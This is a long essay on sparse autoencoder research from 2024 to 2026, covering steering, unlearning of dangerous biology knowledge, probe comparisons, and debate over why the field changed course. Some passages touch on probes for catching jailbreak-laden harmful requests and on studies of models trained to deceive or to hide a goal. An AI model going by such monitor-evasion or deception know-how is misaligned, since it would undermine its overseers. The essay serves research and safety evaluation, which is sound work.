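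With labels from several of the forums, latents scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that a latent with an accurate label often steers the model. Very sparse SAEs, with an L0 of about 10, did no better than less sparse ones.

The comparison with LoRA favors the latents, because the LoRA figure came from AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were tested on simple topics that Jørgensen and Hansen chose because a latent matched them well. They did test prompting on the same topics, and it also improved and stayed ahead of the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept, so better tuning is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

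When Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the answer, the gap between latents and prompts mostly disappeared. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in fluency and in following the instruction, the same kind of damage that the 2024 studies had found. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "*controlled damage*", less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

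## Comparisons with simpler methods and the 2025 reassessment

In 2024, researchers rarely compared SAEs with simpler methods the way AxBench later did for steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (early 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues could name only two published cases in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task.

### Separating facts about cities

The earlier of the two papers, Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, appeared in September 2024. It tested whether SAE latents can separate a city's country from its continent, using 40 single-token cities for which GPT-2 small gave both correctly when prompted with five examples.

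In a typical edit, the model reads a prompt about Toronto, and the researchers replace some of the numbers at the Toronto token with their values for Tokyo. If those numbers encode only the country, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. All pairings of the 40 cities gave 1,600 edits for each fact. An algorithm learned from 70% of the edits which numbers to replace, and the final score is the average accuracy on country and continent for a held-out 20%.

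Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs against two reference points. The lower one copied raw entries of the residual stream. The upper one was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns a rotation of the activation in which the two facts fall on separate entries. These are the scores for changing the country and keeping the continent:

| What the edit copies | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
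| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS directions | 94 | 94 |
| Latents of OpenAI's TopK SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Raw entries | 71 | 73 |
| Latents of Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Latents of two end-to-end SAEs (Braun and colleagues) | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |

A score of about 70 can mean that a method barely separated the facts. With raw entries at layer 1, the model gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the old continent only 46% of the time, and the algorithm had selected 89% of the entries to copy. Copying the whole activation would give similar results, because the continent would then stay correct only when the two cities share one. OpenAI's SAE had similar rates (95% and 51%), so it probably did little better than copying everything.

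Some of the SAE reconstructions lost facts even before anyone edited them. With Bloom's layer 1 reconstruction spliced in, GPT-2 small still got only about half of the answers right, and with one of the end-to-end SAEs it got almost none. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of them and was the best at both preserving and separating the facts. Chaudhary and Geiger noted that results seemed to improve as SAE design improved. The test covered only two facts in one small model, but DAS found separate directions for them and none of the SAEs did.

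### Removing knowledge of biology

The second case was unlearning, or removing a body of knowledge from a trained model. In October 2024, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma chat models forget dangerous biology (*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*). Their test had 1,273 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bioweapons and viral vectors. Gemma 2B got 44% right, but random guessing would get 25%, so they kept only the 172 questions it got right under all 24 orderings of the four options.

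Researchers set a chosen latent to a fixed negative value whenever it fired. One latent in Gemma 2B fires on text about natural selection and mutations, with a maximum activation of about 11. They tested the edit on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model originally answered correctly with over 99% confidence. Setting the latent to zero changed nothing, perhaps because other latents carried much of the same information. At values between −10 and −15, the model's confidence in the correct answer fell, and by about −20 it was over 99% confident in a wrong answer. The model kept its accuracy on unrelated questions at values down to at least −30. The edit wasn't completely reliable, because the model still picked the right answer under 5 of the 24 orderings of the answer choices.

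For the main comparison, Farrell and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They discarded latents that fired often on Wikipedia text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the dangerous text, and edited the top 10, 20 or 50. They compared this with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which retrains part of the model to distort its activations on dangerous text but not on ordinary text.

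Both methods removed a similar amount of biology knowledge. The SAE edits did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but raised next-token loss on web text less. Editing 10 latents added less loss than editing 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of editing with them would have to change a lot. They also noted that the knowledge stays in the model's weights, so this kind of unlearning only makes sense where users can't access them.

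One control tested whether the latents' directions mattered. It kept the original latents as detectors, but each time one fired, it pushed the activation along a randomly chosen latent's direction. In Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much worse, as expected if the biology latents' directions are meaningful. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well as the original ones. The SAE may have served mainly to detect biology in that model, with almost any large push enough to spoil the answer.

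Work on this problem has continued with *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026).

### The positive cases

The published evidence in favour of SAEs was also thin. The best-known case came from Samuel Marks and colleagues, who started with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. It had learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession were correlated in its training data. The researchers read the labels of the latents that the classifier depended on and removed the ones about gender. Unlike a standard fix, this didn't require examples that broke the correlation.

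Another team used SAEs to find undesirable features in a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Karvonen and colleagues switched off SAE latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. This worked better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues called these results promising, but noted that each covered a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

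Anthropic researchers added a fourth case in October 2024, when they trained classifiers to detect biology-related misuse. Classifiers that used SAE latents did slightly better than those that used raw activations. This result also came from a single dataset, but it made probing look like a natural place to test SAEs more thoroughly.

### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. Some questions were easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and some were hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows logically from another. The researchers mostly used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

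To build an SAE probe, they ran the SAE on the last token of each text and averaged each latent's activation separately over the "yes" and "no" examples. They kept the k latents with the largest difference between the two averages and trained a simple classifier on them. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could read and k = 128 for accuracy, with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The competing methods, which worked on the raw activation, were logistic regression (the standard linear probe) and four others, including a small neural network.

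They didn't expect SAE probes to win with plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses information. Their hope was that a short list of meaningful latents would keep a probe from learning the wrong thing when the data were poor. So they tested four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes, with "yes" making up between 5% and 95% of the examples.
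- Wrong labels, with up to half of the training labels flipped.
- Changed text, where the test examples differ from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

A fair comparison was difficult because the team had several SAE probes for every dataset. If a standard probe and six SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.01, the best of the six SAE probes will score about 0.913 on average and beat the standard probe six times out of seven.

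To avoid this, they imagined a practitioner with a set of methods, or "quiver of arrows", who picks whichever does best on validation data and uses it on new data. They ran this procedure with only the standard methods, then again with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores. An SAE probe adds value on this measure only if the practitioner can tell in advance when to use it.

With ample, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average didn't improve at any setting. In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so one SAE probe was compared directly with logistic regression. SAE probes again had no advantage, and they often did worse when the text changed.

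For example, one latent in the "living room" dataset detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the team translated the test sentences into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who read the texts on which it fired would have labelled it "living rooms", with no reason to suspect that it only worked in English.

The team also removed latents that another language model had judged irrelevant to the task. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.05 on two of three datasets, far less than the probes had lost when the text changed.

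### Gains that disappeared

A few months earlier, some of the same researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. After a two-week project with just over 60 datasets, they reported that SAE probes beat the standard methods in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, SAE probes did better on more than 40% of the datasets.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels explained that these gains were probably luck. They had been excited about some very noisy datasets on which SAEs won, but when they had to use validation data to choose between methods, they couldn't reliably pick the winner.

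The advantage Anthropic found for SAEs in its biology classifier shrank too. Anthropic had used each latent's maximum activation over all the tokens in a text, not just its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed standard probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes in that comparison still used only the last token. Anthropic had trained its standard probe on the maximum of each entry in the residual stream, which works badly because single entries don't mean anything.

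Kantamneni and colleagues built a better competitor, which learns which tokens to read:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t, the learned vector v is the direction to look for, and q determines how much weight each token gets. Adding this probe to the standard methods lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

The most striking SAE results came from looking for faults in the datasets. The CoLA dataset contains sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A single latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often conflicted with these labels. For example, it fired on "Our love their", which is labelled grammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a standard probe trained on the faulty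 labels.

In another dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the most useful latent responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe could classify them well without learning anything about style.

At first the team thought only SAEs could have found these problems. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, suggested running the standard probe over a large collection of general text to see which tokens it responded to most. The probe for the ChatGPT dataset responded most to punctuation. Standard probes also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. Still, Kantamneni and Engels found such problems considerably easier to investigate with an SAE, because public tools already describe each latent. They also thought the simpler check would miss a fault that was only the second or third most important signal in the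 data.

Finally, they tested eight SAE designs from the previous two years in the same way. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so improvements in reconstruction over that period had brought little visible benefit for probing.

A reader of their summary argued that even an ideal SAE, with one latent for each of the model's true features, might do worse than a standard probe. They said the model might not represent a concept such as logical entailment as a single direction at layer 20, or at any layer. A standard probe can then combine thousands of weak clues, while a sparse probe can use only k. The person who replied said the results matter little to someone who only wants SAEs for discovering unknown features, but that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people care about. The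 objection about using a single layer seems fair, though the same person doubted that it would make a big difference.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own test, which was more directly related to safety. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, even those containing a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to ignore its rules). They used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20.

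They wanted to know how well the probes would work out of distribution, meaning on data unlike the training data. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests with several jailbreaks, and included disguised harmless prompts, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

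A dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and more than 0.999 out of distribution. A probe on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but was clearly worse than the dense probe out of distribution. The team had expected the reverse, thinking that a dense probe would learn accidental patterns and that a few meaningful latents would generalize to new jailbreaks.

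The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the dense probe because they had never been trained on the model's own conversations. The team tried training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the existing ones. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activation. The table gives the loss of AUROC.

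| SAE | Training data | New data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the probe did almost as well with the reconstruction as with the original activations. Out of distribution, using the reconstruction lowered the score from 0.999 to about 0.951, which raised the chance of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one from at most 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The reconstruction had therefore lost information that the probe needed for unfamiliar jailbreaks. This part of the experiment didn't involve selecting a few latents, so sparse probing can't explain the loss.

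Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure of the sparse probes. The model might not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The SAE might have learned the right concepts badly, or be missing some. Or it might have latents for the accidental patterns that are just as good as those for the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. They guessed that several of these were true. Only the first would be a problem with the whole approach, and better SAEs might fix the second and third.

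The SAE did help in one way, by exposing spurious patterns in the datasets. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team found one that fired on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for them. The team removed this pattern and others before running the tests. This also helped the dense probes, which would otherwise probably have learned the same shortcuts, so the final comparison understates the SAE's contribution.

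### What the team decided

The DeepMind team announced that it was deprioritising fundamental SAE research "for the moment". It would work on other problems, such as comparing models before and after further training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It would keep SAEs as one of its tools.

The team called SAEs "unlikely to be a magic bullet" and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, but it did not call them useless or say that nobody should work on them. It expected them to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling model behaviour, and said it might return to SAE research if there was significant progress on their main problems. It advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to stop trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and instead to find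 the cause of a known flaw and test a fix, citing the Matryoshka SAE as an example of good work. It also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute.

The DeepMind team called its results on probing for harmful intent disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited negative results on probing, unlearning and steering from Kantamneni, Farrell and AxBench. Two of these studies were not fully independent of the team, because its members Nanda and Rajamanoharan had co-authored the 113-dataset study and another member, Arthur Conmy, had co-authored the unlearning paper. AxBench and the test on cities came from other groups, as did a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

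The team's most important argument was that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find compelling cases in which they beat simpler methods. A single failure, by contrast, might mean only that the task suited SAEs badly.

### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who led the work on professions and gender, disagreed with part of this in a public exchange with the team. He argued that sparse probing doesn't test whether SAEs break activations down well. Even if an SAE split every activation into readable parts with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those parts might not carry over to new data any better than a dense probe. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, that counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

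Nanda replied that the combined evidence had changed his mind. Several practical tests had failed, problems such as absorption and missing features had emerged, and the few successes seemed niche or were about discovery. He admitted that the team disagreed about how much the harmful-intent result should count. But he would have been content if SAE probes had come close to the dense probe, and he thought the size of the gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

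Marks accepted much of this but drew different conclusions from different results. He took poor reconstructions as evidence against SAEs. When a simple method unrelated to interpretability did a task just as well, he concluded that the task didn't need interpretability. He counted linear probes among such methods if people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. He applied the same reasoning to his own work, where deleting gendered words from the biographies fixed the profession classifier quite well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Searching the training data by meaning also did well in an exercise where teams tried to uncover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model.

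Marks seems right that sparse probing is a poor test of whether an SAE breaks activations down correctly. But his argument doesn't explain the drop in AUROC when a dense probe is applied to the reconstruction, because that probe could use everything in the SAE's output. It also doesn't address the more direct evidence, such as the London boroughs without latents and the first-letter latents that don't fire. For a developer who wants to catch harmful requests today, it hardly matters which lesson is correct, because the linear probe works better and takes less compute.

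Another reader suggested that an SAE may have found the model's own concept of harmful intent, which differs slightly from the one in the labels. The linear probe scores higher because it learns the labels' concept, but the SAE's might better predict what the model will do. The reader proposed testing this by predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether latents capture the model's concepts.

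The exchange also showed that people had wanted different things from SAEs. Marks hadn't expected them to give an exhaustive and accurate account of a model, and doubted that such an account would be much more valuable than a rough one. He was content to treat SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to how the model works. He conceded that people who had hoped for enumerative safety probably had "a big update to make".

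He still saw a use for SAEs where nobody can collect data that isolates a behaviour. For example, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model telling people what it believes from a model telling them what they want to hear. A commenter asked whether this would come up often, since a team willing to put so much effort into interpretability could put it into collecting data instead.

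### From the reassessment to 2026

Marks followed up with two essays. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argued that researchers should show that their insights can solve a problem, even a toy one, that nobody else can solve. This is a harder test than a benchmark, and it better suits a method promoted mainly for discovery. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he argued that standard machine learning works better for any problem that people can readily detect from a model's behaviour. By that rule, steering a model to mention a named topic was never a promising use of SAEs.

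In December 2025, the DeepMind team turned its change of direction into a general approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that each project start from a goal that matters for AI safety and a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it. Its examples include finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It also recommends "method minimalism", a preference for simple methods. It allows curiosity-driven work, provided that researchers limit their exploration time and then check their findings on a proxy task.

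This approach still allows SAEs if they prove useful, and the same team released Gemma Scope 2 that month. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, criticises the idea of keeping tools such as SAEs and probes but judging them by whether they improve a chosen metric.

Anthropic kept building on sparse latents and released its attribution graphs, made with cross-layer transcoders, within days of DeepMind's update. Conmy called them exciting work, but thought there were still "a lot of ifs" before anything in the SAE family would make a real difference to safety. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the graphs no longer depend on the belief that latents are the model's true units. Researchers prune the graphs heavily, sometimes adjust the latents by hand, and use the result to form hypotheses that they then test.

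This participant's description of SAEs, which Marks largely agreed with, is probably the fairest current assessment. SAEs are one unsupervised learning method among many, like clustering. They can give a quick first impression of a model or dataset without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. They also leave odd gaps and draw boundaries in inconvenient places, and once someone has a specific hypothesis, a supervised method will usually do better.

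Exploring data is the use of SAEs with the clearest support. Smith, Kantamneni and the Anthropic classifier team all found accidental patterns in their datasets by reading latents. This use also avoids several of the problems of 2024. It matters less whether a latent matches a feature of the model, because a person can check the texts directly, for example to see whether one set of prompts contains question marks and the other doesn't. The SAE also doesn't have to come from the model a team is working on. To avoid most of the cost, a team could read its data through Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope's free SAEs, then train a much larger model on the cleaned data.

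It is still unclear whether SAEs are better than simpler methods for exploring data. Kantamneni's team reproduced its SAE findings with an ordinary probe, but only after using the SAE to find out what to look for. Another alternative is to have a language model read the texts, which requires no access to any model's activations.

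## Why the warnings changed few minds before 2025

Nearly all of the problems that led DeepMind's team to change course in March 2025 were already known. Researchers had been reporting them for about a year, usually with a possible fix.

| When | Problem | Who reported it | Where | Repair suggested at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 to June | Reconstructions raise the loss | Commenters on Bloom's SAEs; Gurnee; Gao and colleagues | Forum posts, company paper | Larger and better-trained SAEs |
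| May | Many concepts have no latent | Templeton and colleagues | Company paper | More efficient training |
| May to August | Some features aren't single directions | Engels and colleagues; Smith | Paper, forum post | Grouping latents, studying function first |
| July to August | Latents divide into smaller parts | Bussmann, Pearce and Leask | Forum posts | Combining SAEs of several sizes |
| August to January 2025 | Readability scores miss failures | Anthropic; Heap and colleagues | Company update, paper | Harder tests, random models as controls |
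| September | General latents fail to fire | Chanin and colleagues | Workshop paper | Tied encoders, then nested dictionaries |
| September to October | SAEs lose to simpler methods | Chaudhary and Geiger; Farrell and colleagues | Papers | Better SAEs or better ways to edit |
| October to November | Steering has side effects | Anthropic; O'Brien and colleagues | Company post, paper | Steering only when another latent fires |
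| October | Some error persists at any size | Engels and colleagues | Paper | Better designs, not just bigger ones |
| During 2024 | Standard metrics are only proxies | Makelov and colleagues | Paper | Tests with known answers |

### What the ten cases share

Every row includes work by people who trained SAEs or belonged to a team that did. They planned to keep using SAEs, which is probably why nearly every report of a fault included a suggested fix.

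Many of the warnings were published informally, but that doesn't explain much about why they changed few minds, because good news about SAEs was published informally too. Anthropic put its most influential SAE papers on its own website, and readers were excited about them without waiting for a journal to publish them. Some writers also told readers not to rely on their results, so it was natural to give those results less weight. Anthropic introduced its July 2024 update, which had Olah's notes on dark matter and the weekday circle, with a request to treat the results like those of "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments". Google DeepMind published its early steering results as snippets that "didn't meet our bar for a full paper".

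In 2024 it was hard to know which faults would last. Some shrank within months. The share of dead latents fell from 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE to 7% in OpenAI's, a fairer baseline removed most of Gurnee's "pathological" gap, and nested dictionaries cut absorption by about 90%. Others barely changed. The nonlinear error stays the same size as dictionaries grow, rare concepts still take a great deal of compute to capture, different seeds still give different latents, and a plain linear probe still detects harmful requests better than latents do.

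### Faults that looked fixable

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that "it's extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", explaining why they couldn't say which flaws future SAEs would still have. The same uncertainty had made it reasonable to keep working on SAEs a year earlier.

Researchers had reason to expect that the next fault would be fixed, because they had seen progress on earlier ones. People complained about shrinkage in early 2024, and by the summer three designs reduced it. In June, dead latents were reduced as well. Olah called his July list of remaining problems "The Next Five Hurdles", which suggests he expected the field to overcome them.

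This attitude persisted after the change of course. In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still called absorption "potentially surmountable" and pointed to nested dictionaries as progress. He said that if a general latent is missing because specific ones have replaced it, researchers can work out what happened. His example was a researcher who wants to know whether the model is thinking about a man, finds only a latent for Einstein, and has to figure out the rest.

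The case for a basic fault was also incomplete in 2024. In September, Chanin and colleagues suspected what caused feature absorption but did not prove it until the following year. Templeton and colleagues hoped that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed to find a full set of features. Someone who had read all ten warnings could still have concluded in good faith that sparse autoencoders just needed a lot more work.

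Of all the explanations, this one has the best support, since both the participants' accounts and the published record point to it.

### Better numbers and nothing to check them against

While researchers were finding more faults in SAEs, the curves of reconstruction against sparsity kept improving, which could have reassured people that the method was on track. In the same interview, Nanda pointed out that an SAE might preserve 90% of a model's performance, but nobody knows whether that is good. Catching deception might require 99%, he said, or an SAE that handles deception well might be enough even if it does badly at everything else.

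But the people who published the numbers mostly knew this already. Gao and colleagues had put their 98.2% in a footnote, and Anthropic had called its own metrics proxies. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues introduced a set of practical tests and called the lack of good performance metrics "a major bottleneck" for SAE development. So researchers probably weren't simply misled by the curves.

A more plausible explanation is that people kept working on the curves because a new design could show a measurable gain over the last one, while nobody had a comparable way to show that latents had become truer. The DeepMind team's advice to do much less "hill-climbing" on the trade-off suggests that it thought people had done too much. That advice is the closest thing to testimony here, and the rest of this explanation is inferred from what people published.

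The lack of a ground truth is a better documented reason. Smith and colleagues wrote that without a list of a model's true features, it was "pretty unclear" how well SAEs work. They could see that SAEs found far more structure than chance would produce, but they could also type an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and see that many of the active latents had no clear explanation. Neither observation settles how good an SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues also began their case for testing SAEs on practical tasks with the lack of a ground truth.

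The evidence fits this account. Faults showed up clearly where people knew the right answer, as with the features that a toy model's makers chose, the first letter of a word, or the country Toronto is in. But each fault could have an innocent explanation where nobody knew the answer, as with the London boroughs that had no latent.

Some people looked for a substitute for ground truth. In the toy models of superposition, a person can recognise a feature from the network's weights alone, because the weights visibly line up with the features. A comment from 2024, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, proposed holding SAEs to this standard. One person would supply five real latents and five made-up ones with similar properties, and another would try to tell them apart without looking at a dataset. Success would suggest that the latents belong to the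 model and aren't just patterns in the text it reads. Heap and colleagues tested something related with their randomised transformers, but not until January 2025.

### A view that few people wrote down

According to Smith, the strong feature hypothesis, which he also called "SAE realism", was extremely widespread among interpretability researchers in 2024 and very rarely spelled out. Part of his evidence came from rereading his own essay. He noticed that he had assumed readers would recognise the view without much description. He had also been polite about it, which suggested to him that he had expected readers to agree with it, at least initially.

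Lewis Smith deliberately softened his essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, which he published on 2 August 2024. He noted in it that the views were his own and not his team's. He later said he had hedged to avoid writing a post entitled "here's why SAEs are doomed".

Smith traced the view to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper excited many people, and when SAEs then seemed to find interpretable directions, that looked like confirmation. This was weak evidence because an SAE can only return directions. If a model stored some of its concepts in another form, the SAE would still output directions, and many of them might still be interpretable.

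A vague hypothesis is also hard to refute. The weekday circle was a clear counterexample to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but within about two months Olah restated the claim so that the circle fitted it. His restatement was reasonable, but it meant nobody had to count the circle as evidence against the hypothesis. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued that accounts based on superposition were incomplete, because the positions of latents relative to each other contain structure that they leave out. It left open whether completing them would take a collection of special cases, a few added concepts, or a new theory.

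The evidence for how widespread the view was comes from testimony. Besides Smith's account, there is a statement from Marks, who said in March 2025 that he hadn't been keeping track of how many people, "maybe most", cared about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety. Marks was at the centre of the field, so the fact that he missed this fits Smith's claim that people rarely stated what they believed. The papers are more guarded. For example, Bricken and colleagues hedged their conjecture about a true set of features.

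### Demonstrations without baselines

Nanda said that interpretability researchers often have a clever idea, find a case where it works, and produce a flashy example. He called Golden Gate Claude "awesome", but said the demo didn't show whether a Statue of Liberty Claude was also possible.

The averages came later than the examples and seem to have got less notice. Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude in May, and in October it published the test of 29 latents, which had much less tidy results. Nobody seems to have measured how many people saw each, so the claim that the examples influenced people more than the averages rests on Nanda's recollection and common sense.

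Garriga-Alonso offers a more social explanation, attributing much of SAEs' popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of excitable young people Nanda was mentoring. His account is second-hand, since he says he didn't follow the hype at its peak, but it is consistent with the number of papers on both sides of the SAE debate that list Nanda as a co-author.

There is more evidence for missing baselines as an explanation. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that during their project they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, worked hard on a competing method, and saw the gain vanish. They "really wanted SAEs to win", and found the pattern discouraging until they accepted that a careful negative result was worth publishing. If two people looking for strong baselines were repeatedly misled at first, others who weren't looking could easily have come away with a favourable impression.

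Some of the relevant evidence dated from 2023. That summer, a researcher who later commented on the DeepMind post had worked in a training programme, comparing simple ways of finding directions in a model. Subtracting class averages worked well for both classifying and steering, while linear probes classified well but were no use for steering. AxBench reported nearly the same pattern in 2025. The 2023 results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they deserved more prominence. The group hadn't tested SAEs because people were only just discovering them.

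Opinion moved soon after the baselines arrived, as we'd expect if the lack of them had kept people from changing their minds. AxBench came out in January 2025, the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues followed within weeks, and the DeepMind post came in March. Other causes could produce the same timing, but few would lead us to expect it.

### Different hopes

The ten warnings concerned different hopes for SAEs. The missing London boroughs and the persistent reconstruction error are evidence against a complete account of the model, but they reveal little about whether a latent is readable. Only two of the ten, steering and the comparisons with simpler methods, directly tested whether SAEs were useful, and most of that evidence came out between September and November. Someone who only wanted a useful tool could have read everything published before September and found little reason to stop using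 SAEs.

In the exchange after the DeepMind post, Nanda said that the initial, very ambitious hopes were that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break the model down completely. Marks had never counted on a complete account. He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's thinking where no data can isolate the behaviour. So the two drew different conclusions from the results, even where they agreed on the facts.

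Nanda also described his earlier reasoning as a kind of bet. He had thought that SAEs might turn out to be hugely important, and that this chance alone justified a lot of work on them. On this reasoning, evidence of a fault matters only if it makes that outcome less likely. Suppose someone gives SAEs a 20% chance of transforming the field and thinks anything above 10% justifies the work. A warning that lowers their estimate to 17% would not change their plans. Several more warnings could take it below 10%, and their plans would then change all at once. From outside, this would look like a long period of indifference followed by a sudden reversal.

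The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Nanda's account. He said that several failures together, rather than any single experiment, changed his mind. Smith and colleagues made a similar point about the whole field. They thought the best justification for its large investment in SAEs was the hope that SAEs would transform everything else people wanted to do with interpretability.

### Early doubters

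A few people expressed broad doubts in 2024. On 5 May, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's forthcoming paper on Claude 3 Sonnet might do, with a probability for each.

| What the paper might do | Probability | Did it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have people judge whether a latent's texts look coherent | 99% | yes |
| Turn hand-picked latents up or down | 95% | yes |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | yes |
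| Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat methods like LoRA | 20% | no |
| Show that a model running through its SAE loses harmful abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | no |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | no |
| Find and fix a new bug that wasn't in that data | 5% | no |
| Use high reconstruction error to detect anomalies | 15% | no |
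| Train a model against disturbances to its latents | 10% | no |
| Make arbitrary edits, not chosen by looking at latents first | 5% | no |

Casper expected the first three because researchers had already done such things. The other seven were results that could show SAEs competing with existing techniques. His probabilities add up to 3.74 and the paper did three, so it fell short of his expected total by less than one. In *EIS XIII* (2024), which he published the same day as the paper, he praised the paper's "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said that it had "underperformed".

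In the same post, Casper began to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did, meaning that the research might mainly serve to make the company look responsible. A list of missing experiments can't establish a motive, and Templeton and colleagues had said in their paper that they hadn't shown any features to be useful for safety. Some items on the list also had little to do with understanding a model, and Casper himself noted that fine-tuning through an SAE "wouldn't be interp". But the list was a very good prediction about comparisons with other methods, since it identified the gap that AxBench and Kantamneni's team filled the following year.

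Someone then used the list to create a play-money forecasting market on Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, which had 18 traders. Researchers had until 26 May 2025 to achieve the eight items on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no" that June, after its creator had invited anyone to argue otherwise. We can learn very little from this result, because the market would have resolved to "no" even if SAEs had beaten every competitor at two important jobs. Three items were already done, so a "yes" needed five of the remaining seven, and Casper had expected the paper to achieve only one of them.

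That autumn, Nanda posted a more relevant forecasting question, on whether SAEs or a similar method would beat the baselines on a practical task within a year. In October 2024 the forecast was 63%, which Casper thought was too low. So even one of the best-known sceptics expected SAEs to do well over the next year. He criticized them because nobody had yet shown they were competitive.

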